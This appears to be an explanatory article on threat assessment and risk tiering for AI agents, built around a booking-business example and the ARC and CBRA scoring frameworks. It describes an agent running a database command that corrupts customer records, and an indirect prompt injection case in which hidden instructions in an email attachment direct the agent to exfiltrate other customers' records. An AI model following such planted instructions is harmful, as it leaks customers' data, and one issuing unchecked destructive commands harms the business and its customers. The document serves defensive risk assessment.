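# Threat assessment and risk mapping for AI agent systems

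## What a threat assessment of an AI agent has to establish

A threat assessment of an AI agent is a structured study of what the agent is, what it can access, what could go wrong, what harm would follow and how likely that harm is. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with some independence from its user. Organisations use agents to answer customers' emails, write and run software, search company records and place orders. Whoever is responsible for an agent uses the assessment to decide whether to run it, what to let it access and which of its actions a person should approve first. The assessment's main written product is a risk map, which links each threat to the part of the system where it enters and to the harm it could cause.

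### What an AI agent consists of

A simple chatbot gives one answer to each message, while an agent works in a loop. The model plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again until it finishes the task or gives up. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists the components around the model: memory for the current task and for longer periods, retrieval systems that look up stored documents, tools for jobs such as browsing or running code, and connections to outside software.

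The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) give a similar description in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which defines "SI agents" as systems that take in information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. A typical one has at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools, and some contain several sub-agents. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, so an "SI agent" in a federal document is an AI agent.

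Permissions matter as much to an assessor as any of these parts. A tool determines what kind of action an agent can take, and a permission determines which records, accounts or machines it can take that action on. A database tool is much less worrying when the agent can only read from the database than when it can also write to it.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for modelling threats to agents, describes a solo developer who runs an online booking platform with the help of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw can run commands on a computer, read and write files, browse the web, send messages and keep memories from one session to the next. An email plugin lets it handle customer support. When a customer writes in, the model interprets the email and uses tools to fetch or change the booking. The agent's permissions determine whether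 it can also look up other customers' bookings.

### The basic terms

Suppose a customer of this business asks to move a booking from Friday to Saturday. The agent reads the email, finds the record, changes the date and writes back. Even this small task can illustrate the field's vocabulary, most of which comes from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012).

A threat is an event or circumstance that could cause harm through the system, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, the agent might change the wrong booking or include another customer's phone number in its reply. A threat source is the person, organisation or condition that the threat comes from, and the agent's own errors count as one. A single threat can have several possible sources. The agent might disclose the phone number because a dishonest customer tricked it, the developer merged two customer files by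 mistake, or it confused two people with the same surname. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could result from an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure, and an assessment that considers only attackers would miss the last three.

A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or set off by accident. The booking agent has a vulnerability if its database account can open every customer's record when the errand needs only one. Vulnerabilities also exist outside the software, in poorly defined procedures, dependence on suppliers and the way an organisation runs itself. For example, a scan of the code would not reveal that nobody in the business looks at the emails the agent has sent.

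Likelihood is the probability that a threat occurs, given the controls in place. NIST splits the estimate into the chance that the event starts and the chance that it then does harm, and ties it to a stated period, such as the next six months or the next year. The split is useful because the two chances can differ widely. A business with a public support address can be almost sure that somebody will send it a dishonest email within a year, yet the chance that such an email extracts a customer's record may be small. For deliberate threats, the assessor considers the attacker's intent, capability and choice of target. For accidents, the assessor uses past incidents and whatever data exist.

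Impact is the harm that follows if the threat occurs. A wrong date might mean the business has to apologise and give a refund, while a leak of the whole customer list could bring legal penalties and drive customers away. The leak would also harm the people in the records, and NIST counts harm to individuals and other organisations as well as to the system's owner. Risk combines likelihood and impact. An assessor can state it as one value, or as several when the kinds of harm are too different to add together.

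A control is a measure that lowers likelihood or impact, such as a permission limit or an approval step. Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place. If the developer must approve every outgoing email, a leak by email becomes less likely, but when busy, the developer may approve a message without reading it. The developer has to decide whether to accept that residual risk.

### Where the method comes from

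NIST's 2012 guide, SP 800-30, replaced the *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002). NIST wrote it for US federal information systems but invites other organisations to use it. An organisation following the guide prepares the assessment, conducts it, communicates the results, and maintains it as circumstances change. The assessment is one step in a larger cycle, in which the organisation first decides how much risk it will tolerate, then assesses its risks, responds to them and monitors what happens.

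The guide requires no particular format or level of rigour, so the booking developer could follow it in a few pages. NIST also cautions in the guide that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement" and that their results depend on the data, the method and the skill of the people doing the work. This caution is particularly relevant to agents because their behaviour is hard to predict.

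According to NIST, an assessor can start from threat sources and work out what they might do, from the assets and harms that matter most and work back to possible causes, or from known weaknesses and look for events that could exploit them. All three approaches use the same factors in a different order, but the choice can bias the result. A developer who starts from hostile customers may never consider the agent's own mistakes, whereas one who starts from the harm of incorrect customer bookings will probably consider both. NIST therefore suggests a second pass from another starting point.

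The other ancestor is software threat modelling, in which engineers diagram how data moves through a program and look for ways to abuse each part. Its best-known checklist is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999. Engineers check each part of the diagram for the six threats that the letters stand for: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

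### What agents change

An AI agent interprets what it reads and selects its own actions, whereas conventional software carries out instructions that a programmer fixed in advance. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, drew this contrast in *Agent Security RFI*, its reply to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and concluded that organisations now have to trust a system's judgement as well as its execution.

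Text can therefore act as an instruction. The model inside the booking agent receives both the developer's instructions and the customer's email as text, and nothing reliably separates the words it should follow from the words it should only take into account. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by placing instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent follows them. The attacker may type the instructions to the agent directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave them in a web page, document or email that the agent later reads.

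Van hamme and colleagues work through an indirect case in which a malicious customer sends the booking business a support email with an attachment. The attachment contains instructions to look up other customers' records and send them out, hidden in comments or invisible characters that a human would not notice. The agent opens the attachment because its job is to handle support email, which is also why the business cannot simply close the channel. The customer needs no stolen password and little technical skill.

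Defences such as filters that try to detect injected instructions make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't rule it out. Van hamme and colleagues compare the attack to code injection, in which an intruder's code runs with all the powers of the host program. They infer that the damage ultimately depends on what the agent can do with its tools and permissions. Assessors therefore spend much of their effort on what the agent can reach. For example, an agent that can open only the sender's own booking can reveal little, even if an attacker fools it completely.

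An agent's errors also turn into actions. A reader may catch a wrong date in a chatbot's answer, but an agent with write access enters that date into a record. In another case from the booking business, which involves no attacker, a developer makes a routine request and the model writes a database command that omits the condition specifying which bookings to change. The command corrupts customers' records, triggers mistaken refunds and puts wrong figures into reports.

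Van hamme and colleagues slightly overstate the novelty of such harm when they call it a qualitatively new category of risk, on the grounds that damage to records on this scale normally takes an adversary. Human administrators have made the same mistake with the same kind of command, and NIST listed human error among its threat sources in 2012. The difference now is that an agent can issue commands all day with nobody reviewing them. The practical advice to assess accidental sources as rigorously as hostile ones still holds.

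Federal guidance has begun to reflect this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Actions caused by prompt injection do not qualify, because an adversary instructed them. The botched database command is harder to classify. Nobody instructed the agent to corrupt the records, but it may have stayed within every permission it had, and whether it broke an "implicit" policy is debatable. An assessor who collected only attacks and control incidents could leave it out, even though it may be the most likely of these events in a business of this size.

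### The sequence of steps

The work falls into six steps, each of which uses what the one before it produced.

| Step | What happens | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and description | The assessor lists the agents in use and records each one's model, tools, memory and permissions | An account of what each agent is and can reach |
| Tiering | The assessor places each agent in a risk tier, a class that decides how much scrutiny and control it gets | A decision on how deeply to study each agent |
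| Threat mapping | The assessor goes through the system part by part, noting what could go wrong and where it would enter | A risk map |
| Impact analysis | The assessor and the people who depend on the system judge who would suffer and how badly | A grade of harm for each entry on the map |
| Scoring and testing | The assessor estimates likelihood, combines it with impact, and checks the estimates by trying attacks and failures on the system | A ranked list of risks, with the evidence for each |
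| Decision | The person responsible accepts the residual risk, adds controls or withdraws the agent | A record of the choice and the reasons for it |

An omission at one step affects every later step. If the developer forgets to list the email plugin, the risk map will have no entry for customers' emails, and careful scoring later will not correct the omission. Tiering saves effort, because an organisation with hundreds of agents cannot study them all in depth. The booking developer has only one agent and can decide its tier in a minute.

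The order is a convention, and assessors depart from it. Van hamme and colleagues grade the possible harms first and then trace how each could come about, which is the second of NIST's three starting points. Assessors also return to earlier steps, because a test may reveal a route that nobody had mapped, and a new control changes the likelihoods they have already estimated.

### Four terms that people confuse

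Threat modelling identifies what could go wrong and how. It produces a set of scenarios, which need not include estimates of how likely or serious they are. Risk assessment is broader: it takes such scenarios, adds likelihood and impact, and ranks the results so that someone can act on them. The terms are used loosely, and Van hamme and colleagues call MATRA a threat modelling framework although it ends by producing risk scores.

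"Impact assessment" commonly means either the step of a risk assessment that grades harm or a separate exercise such as a privacy impact assessment, in which an organisation examines what a system would do to people's personal information. The booking business might need a privacy impact assessment even if no attacker ever targeted it, because the agent reads customers' messages.

A maturity assessment instead grades how consistently and systematically an organisation carries out a process, in this case assessing its agents. It does not measure how dangerous any one agent is. A bank could earn a high maturity level for reviewing all its agents on schedule and still run one that can move customers' money. The booking developer may have no written process at all, but if the agent can only read tomorrow's calendar, it can do little damage.

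## Listing the agents and describing what each can reach

The first step is the inventory, which the booking developer can write from memory. A company with a thousand staff usually can't, because agents often come into use without anyone ordering them. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), describes agents that begin as a plugin, a feature somebody switches on in a subscription service, or a quick script that later gains access to several systems. Security staff use the term "shadow agents" for agents that colleagues set up without approval.

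### Finding the agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 about where shadow agents turn up. The most common answer was internal automation and scripting environments (51%), followed by language-model platforms with their custom assistants and plugins (47%). Developer-built workflows and subscription software with built-in automation each came to 40%. A search that starts from the list of approved software would miss many of these agents.

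A better search draws on several kinds of evidence. Staff can report what they have automated, though someone who ticked a box in a sales program may not realise that it started an agent. Administrators can list the outside programs that staff have allowed into their email and documents, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another without the user's password. Bills from model providers and newly issued API keys, which programs use much as people use passwords, point to agents that developers built themselves. An agent that runs on someone's own computer, under that person's login, leaves fewer traces. NIST noted in *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, that local agents make a central register hard to keep. The booking business's agent is local, since OpenClaw runs on the developer's personal workstation.

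Estimates of how many agents go unrecorded are rough. In the Alliance's survey, 82% of respondents had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The Alliance contrasts this with the 68% who were confident that they could see their agents. Both figures can be right, however, because an organisation that searches hard will find more unknown agents and have better grounds for confidence. The 82% also counts organisations rather than agents, so a bank that found one unknown agent counts the same as a bank that found hundreds.

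Other figures mostly cover AI in general rather than agents. In Riley's *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (2026), 99% of 2,800 security staff in ten countries said their organisations had found "ungoverned AI" in the past year, but only 9% could discover and classify it automatically. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 17.6% of organisations could not tell whether employees used unapproved AI tools, up from 6.3% in 2025. The figure for unapproved agents was 21.1%.

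Two studies compared the AI tools that companies expected or had approved with the tools they actually used. The security company Reco collected data from large enterprises' systems and found that 80% of AI tools ran without oversight, though many of those tools may not be agents (Muncaster, 2026, *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*). Malwarebytes' ThreatDown found that 30% of companies that had predicted five or fewer AI tools had 16 or more (cited in SecureWorld, *Shadow AI's Next Act*).

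All these figures come from companies that sell security or governance products, or from surveys that such companies paid for. They are good evidence that incomplete inventories are common, but a particular organisation can't use them to work out how many agents it has missed, so it should treat its first list as a draft and search again. The Alliance also recommends that whenever an agent is created, the organisation name an owner, write down the agent's purpose and review its permissions.

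### What to record

The table below lists the fields of a usable record and the later work that depends on each one. The right-hand column shows the entries for the deployment that Van hamme and colleagues describe.

| Field | Why a later step needs it | Entry for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Somebody has to accept the residual risk and answer for the agent after an incident | The developer |
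| Purpose | Tiering depends on what the agent is for, and testers need a description of normal behaviour | Answers support email, checks sign-ups, investigates customers' errors, deploys fixes to a test site |
| Model | A new model may behave differently, so old test results may no longer hold | Anthropic's Claude, over the internet |
| Channels | Threat mapping looks for the places where outsiders' text comes in | Telegram for the developer's instructions, email for customers, and any web page the agent reads |
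| Tools | They determine which kinds of harmful action are possible | Shell commands, web browser, file reading and writing, messaging, memory search |
| Data | Impact analysis grades the harm to each set of data | Production database of customers, bookings and invoices; source code; deployment scripts |
| Credentials | They show how far a compromise could spread and what the owner would have to cancel | Keys for Claude and other outside services; the production database login |
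| Memory | A planted instruction or a mistake can persist into later sessions | Conversation history and long-term memory |
| Connected agents | One agent's error or compromise can affect another | None |
| Approval and stopping | Likelihood depends partly on whether a person checks an action first | The developer can stop the agent, but its actions need no confirmation |

The database is the business's only authoritative record of its customers, bookings and invoices, yet OpenClaw has no database tool in this deployment. The agent reaches the database by running a command-line program through its shell tool, and the login is in a configuration file beside the product's source code. An assessor who only copied the tool names from OpenClaw's settings would leave out the most important data in the business. The entry for each tool should therefore list what the agent can reach with it.

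Tools that an agent loads from elsewhere need the same care. Reco examined 500 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. According to Muncaster, half could run shell commands, more than eight in ten could read or write local files, and about three-quarters could send data out over a network. A server listed in the inventory under a harmless-sounding name could have any of these abilities.

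The approval entry should name which actions need approval and who gives it. NIST warns that an agent that asks too often trains its user to click "allow" without thinking, much as attackers wear people down with repeated login prompts. The developer might insist on approving refunds and deletions but let the agent answer routine questions without approval.

It also helps to record a date when the owner must renew or retire each agent. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for retiring agents, and a forgotten agent may still hold its permissions and credentials.

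### Why an agent needs its own identity

In computing, an identity is the identifier under which a person or program acts, and credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, give it access. NIST advises against lending an agent a person's login, even though that is the quickest way to get the agent working. Its first reason is that this destroys accountability. When a person and an agent share an account, the log records both under one name, and an investigator has to work out who did what. Riley reports that 53% of the organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey logged agents' activity under a developer's identity or access token, and that two in five could not reconstruct what an agent had done.

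An agent that runs under a person's account tends to have far more access than its task requires. With the developer's own login, for example, it can generally reach whatever the developer can.

Shared credentials also make an agent harder to cut off. If the booking website and the agent use the same database login, the developer can't change the password to stop the agent without also disconnecting the website. If the agent had its own database account, the developer could disable that account alone and see from the logs which queries the agent had made.

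An account meant for software can cause the same trouble if several programs share it. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that is short of time and gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad rights. The agent awards contracts without competition and changes suppliers' bank details, and afterwards nobody can clearly reconstruct what happened. Reusing an account to meet a deadline is common.

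NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, with a link to the user or system that operates it so that investigators can tell on whose behalf it acted. NIST also recommends credentials that expire soon and allow only a narrow range of actions. Anyone who copies a long-lived API key from a configuration file can use it, because the key doesn't prove who is presenting it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which an agent's identity depends on a digital signature of its current code and model. The system would check that signature before every critical operation, so it could isolate an altered agent.

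In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should be fixed or change with the task. By August, NIST considered existing standards, including OAuth 2.0, a good enough starting point for businesses. It described work on consumers' agents as still in its early phases, partly because a company may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

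Giving an agent a separate identity lets people trace its actions and adjust its access, but an agent fooled by a malicious email can still misuse whatever access it has. NIST adds that even a tightly restricted agent may come across forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. In the booking business, a new database account with narrow permissions would achieve little if the agent could still open a file containing the old login.

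### Drawing the data flow diagram

The inventory record lists what an agent can reach, and a data flow diagram shows how data moves between those parts. Van hamme and colleagues base theirs on architecture documents, source code, deployment settings and any existing security documents. The assessor first draws the external actors, which are the people and outside services that exchange data with the system. The assessor then adds the processes (running programs) and the data stores, such as databases and folders. Arrows between them show what data moves and in which direction.

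The assessor then marks the trust boundaries, which separate parts of the system that different people control or that have different privileges. An arrow that crosses a boundary shows something coming from a less trusted place or going to one, so the assessor pays special attention to these crossings when mapping threats.

The gateway, the OpenClaw process that handles all traffic between the messaging channels, the model and the tools, is at the centre of the booking business's diagram. Telegram and email each have arrows in both directions because the agent receives and sends messages on both. The agent reaches the source code and the production database through the tool engine, a separate process that runs shell commands and handles files. The website, the payment program and the reporting dashboard aren't part of the agent, but they use the same database. The diagram needs arrows for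 them to show that a bad database command could disrupt payments.

The path of one support email shows where the boundaries are:

1. A customer's message crosses the first boundary when the email plugin brings it to the gateway on the developer's workstation.
2. The gateway sends the text to Anthropic's servers, where Claude interprets it and requests a database query.
3. The tool engine runs the query, and the gateway returns the result to Claude.
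4. Claude drafts a reply, which the gateway emails to the customer.

The third step therefore sends the customer's booking details to the model's provider. A developer who thinks of the agent as a program on the workstation could easily overlook this.

OpenClaw can also run some of its work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can access. The sandbox is off by default. If the developer turns it on, it contains only the tool engine, and the messaging tool and the browser still run outside it. A diagram that put a single box called "agent" inside the sandbox would wrongly suggest that the agent could no longer send data out.

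The usual method needs two changes for agents. Because an agent chooses its own actions, the diagram should include every connection its permissions allow, even those no task has used yet. The assessor should also mark each arrow that carries text written by outsiders, such as a customer's email or a web page, because it could contain a prompt injection.

The diagram also helps the assessor list the assets, the things that need protection. Van hamme and colleagues find seven in the booking business: API credentials, messaging accounts, workspace files, conversation history and memory, the agent application, the production database and the platform's end users. The end users are included because an attacker who controlled the agent could message them in the developer's name and trick them into revealing their passwords.

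### Google's shorter self-assessment

An organisation that wants a quicker start can use Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire based on the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). It has seven questions, which cover:

- whether the agent has its own identity, with access only to what it needs;
- whether it keeps a clear record of its actions, inputs and outputs;
- whether people can oversee actions that involve critical systems or sensitive data;
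- whether its model has built-in defences against prompt injection and harmful output;
- whether policy limits guard against misuse of data and systems;
- whether it checks incoming requests for attacks and its own responses for leaks;
- whether anyone has tested it against prompt injection.

The user then receives a report that sorts these safeguards into those in place and those that need consideration. Google relates them to two risks, the disclosure of sensitive data and "rogue actions", in which the agent does something its user did not intend, through its own error or an attack. The booking developer could answer the questions in a few minutes. The answer to the first would be "no", since the agent uses a database login that isn't its own, and the answer to the third would probably be "no" as well, since the agent acts without confirmation.

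The questionnaire has no questions about who owns the agent, what it is for, which data it can reach, what it remembers or which other agents it works with. An agent that can only read a calendar could therefore get the same report as one with the login to a production database. The questionnaire also doesn't cover who might attack the agent, or how likely or serious a failure would be, so the user can't rank the gaps it finds. The report's advice on testing only repeats the question. Google describes the tool as a way to "start conversations and guide further research", and it works best as a prompt for filling in the full record.

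## Sorting agents into risk tiers

Once an organisation has listed its agents, the assessor places each one in a risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny and control the agent gets and who has to approve it. A company with 400 agents might let a team leader approve the least risky ones after reading a one-page form, and pay outside testers to examine the most dangerous. An agent placed in too low a tier may go into use before anyone has mapped the threats to it, and if too many agents end up in the top tier, reviewers have little time for each.

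Because tiering comes before the detailed study, it relies on properties that an assessor can read from the inventory record. Most schemes use some version of these five:

- autonomy, or how far the agent acts without its user's direction or approval;
- authority to act, which ranges from reading a record to changing it or paying somebody;
- reach, meaning how many systems the agent can touch and whether any of them belong to outsiders;
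- reversibility, or whether anyone can undo what the agent has done (the booking developer can restore a booking from a backup but can't recall an email);
- data sensitivity, which depends on the harm that would follow if the agent leaked or corrupted the data.

A tier indicates how much damage an agent could do. The assessor estimates the likelihood of that damage later.

### Five levels of autonomy

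Autonomy is the hardest of these properties to grade, because "human oversight" can mean anything from approving every step to glancing at a log once a month. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | Control everything; the agent carries out its own suggestions only after approval |
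| L2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan together and divide the tasks | Edit the agent's work or take over a task at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Give feedback, pause the agent and request changes |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that requires consent | Approve or reject, and supply what is missing |
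| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision itself | Read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues show that autonomy is a design choice by keeping the model, the tools and the request constant and changing only the autonomy level. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At L2, the user edits the agent's plan and still does the data analysis. At L4, the agent chooses the datasets and interrupts only to ask for a login or to confirm the format of the report. At L5, it hands over a finished report. A very capable agent can therefore run at L1, and a weak one at L5 if the task is simple.

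Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, meaning the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but if it runs in the background all day without supervision, it has a lot of autonomy. Another agent might have dozens of powerful tools but ask its user before using any of them. Tiers based on autonomy alone would place the calculator agent in the higher risk tier.

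Neighbouring levels can also differ less in risk than they appear to. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that needs only one click of approval to do what an L5 agent does alone carries similar risks. An L4 agent may also not recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it fails, a user provides L4-style approvals in the next round, then L3-style advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. This partly measures competence, so a reckless agent that never asks for help and often gets things wrong would fail the first round and could receive a lower level than its behaviour warrants. For tiering, an assessor will learn more from the agent's settings,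 which show what it can't do without a person's consent.

### How ARC assigns a tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), from the Responsible AI Institute, sets out one of the most detailed schemes made specifically for agents. It covers agents that organisations build themselves and classifies each as low, medium or high risk.

The assessor first records the agent's name, industry, region and type. ARC has seven types, from knowledge assistants that answer questions to physical agents such as self-driving cars. The assessor then uses a checklist to establish whether the system is an agent, which means it must pursue a goal, receive information from its environment and be able to affect that environment. A full "agentic system" also works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a defined stopping point. These answers help the assessor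 understand the system but don't affect its tier.

Next, the assessor chooses one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions.

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts, but a person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | One specific task | A whole function or domain | The whole enterprise |
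| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained workflows | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Creates or changes content | Full authority to execute transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or third-party systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The whole enterprise or the public |
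| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or harmless | Internal or confidential | Regulated or the organisation's most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines a little | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences from it |
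| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external routes |

An agent is in Tier 3 if it scores 3 on any dimension or has an autonomy level of L5. Otherwise, a score of 2 on any dimension or an average of at least 1.5 puts it in Tier 2. Only an agent that scores 1 on every dimension can be in Tier 1. An autonomy level of L3 or L4 can also move a "borderline" agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2, although Liu and colleagues don't define "borderline".

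Each tier comes with examples of controls. Tier 1 agents need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds limits on behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 can require third-party validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and perhaps board approval before deployment. A final checklist, which covers matters such as credit decisions and personal data, affects which controls ARC recommends but not the agent's tier.

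The assessor asks extra questions about coding assistants because their output is software that somebody will run. These questions cover 20 capabilities, four ways of deploying the assistant and 20 specific risks, such as hidden instructions in a configuration file. The tier still depends on the autonomy level and the twelve scores.

### Testing the rule on ARC's own examples

Liu and colleagues score a typical agent of each type. They describe the results as illustrative, since a real agent may differ from the typical one.

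| Agent type | Autonomy level | Dimensions scored 3 | Total | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | L5 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity | 28 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | L3 | System reach, data egress paths | 25 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Physical agent | L5 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | 23 | 1.92 | 3 |
| Decision support system | L1–L2 | Data sensitivity | 17 | 1.42 | 3 |
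| Transaction agent | L3 | None | 15 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | L1–L2 | None | 14 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete) | L1 | None | 14 | 1.17 | 2 |

The decision support system shows why the rule is needed. It only advises the person who makes the final decision, but some such systems read regulated medical or financial data. A simple average of 1.42 would fall below the 1.5 threshold and hide that exposure. Liu and colleagues call their alternative a "critical dimension" approach because one serious property is enough to raise the tier.

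As published, the average in the rule can never change an agent's tier, although it was kept to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2. If every score is 1, the average is 1, which is below 1.5. If the average is 1.5 or more, at least one score must be 2 or 3, and that score has already put the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3. An assessor could skip the calculation and use the highest score.

Tier 1 is therefore almost empty. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each give 531,441 combinations. If we ignore autonomy levels, one combination leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2, and the remaining 99% lead to Tier 3. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, but none of the seven examples falls in Tier 1 either. Memory within a single session is enough to rule out Tier 1, and agents that work in a loop nearly always have such memory. Even the autocomplete tool, which suggests code for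 a developer to accept or ignore, falls in Tier 2 because it remembers the session and can see confidential source code, although Liu and colleagues list Tier 1 as the expected result for autocomplete elsewhere in the same paper.

Under this rule, a single doubtful score can also change an agent's tier. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as able to execute financial or commercial actions, such as purchases and payments, but give them 1 for action authority, the score for "read-only or advisory" systems. By the rubric's wording, the score should be 3, which would raise the total from 15 to 17, the average from 1.25 to 1.42, and the tier from 2 to 3. They also give these agents 2 for persistence, the score for memory within a session, although they describe them as using account history kept across sessions. Correcting that too would bring the total to 18.

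Increasing the score on one dimension by two points raises the average by only 0.17. Under the highest-score rule, the same increase can move an agent from routine internal review to third-party validation. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of ARC, and taking the highest score makes this more serious because one assessor's generous or harsh score on a single dimension can decide the result. Two people should therefore score each agent independently and discuss any dimension where one of them gave a 3.

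ARC would put the calculator from Feng and colleagues' discussion in Tier 3 if it ran all day at L5, even though it can only do arithmetic. Feng and colleagues say that careful development of an L5 agent may be justified if it works in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world, but the L5 rule has no exception for such an agent.

Liu and colleagues accept that their approach may discourage tools with high risks and high rewards, such as the software that Britain's National Health Service introduced to transcribe speech in clinics despite its high-risk features. But they argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. If an organisation flags the high-risk property early, they say, developers can build safeguards around it, and the product is more likely to survive when binding laws take effect.

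This is a good argument for flagging the property, and the corrected transaction agent supports it, because an agent with full authority to make payments would have averaged below the 1.5 threshold. But it doesn't address scarce attention. With the transaction agent corrected, five of the seven examples are in the top tier, and an organisation with hundreds of agents would still have to decide which to examine first. Liu and colleagues also offer no data for their prediction that stricter governance leads to better innovation in the long run.

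### What US bank examiners may consider

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal term for AI. The OCC suggests that a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the transfer of agency, meaning how much of the deciding and acting the bank hands over to the system. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

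ARC's published examples rank two similar systems the other way round, with the agent that executes payments in Tier 2 and the decision support system that only gives advice in Tier 3. An assessor following the OCC's reasoning would want a strong explanation for that order, and would probably find the doubtful score for action authority while looking for one.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists more specific factors that a bank could weigh: reversibility, customer and financial impact, data sensitivity, the scope of the agent's permissions, and how much other systems depend on the agent. It also explains that "human-in-the-loop" generally means a person reviews and approves an action before it happens, while "human-on-the-loop" means a person monitors the system and has both the authority and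 the practical ability to step in. In the booking business, the developer might be asleep when the agent answers an email, so the ability to stop it would offer little protection.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own systems, and that nothing in it is an enforceable standard. Banks also don't need to define a separate appetite for AI risk, because examiners are to treat AI as adding to existing risks, such as operational or credit risk. Morrison Foerster nevertheless advises banks that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider. A bank that ignored it might be less prepared for an examiner's questions.

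### Multiplying the scores

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) starts from the worst that could happen if a system makes a mistake or someone misuses it. The assessor scores four factors from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplies them:

System risk = Criticality × Autonomy × Permission × Impact

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can act without approval. Permission is what it can read, write, execute or delegate. Impact is the greatest plausible harm from one adverse event. A tool that suggests marketing copy scores 1 on each factor and 1 overall. The highest possible overall score is 81.

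Multiplying the scores has an advantage over ARC's rule because every improvement lowers the total. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview of the method, gives this as the main argument for the formula. If a company requires approval for an agent's sensitive actions and the agent's autonomy score drops from 2 to 1, the total halves, whatever the other three scores are. Under ARC, the agent would stay in Tier 3 as long as any other score was still 3.

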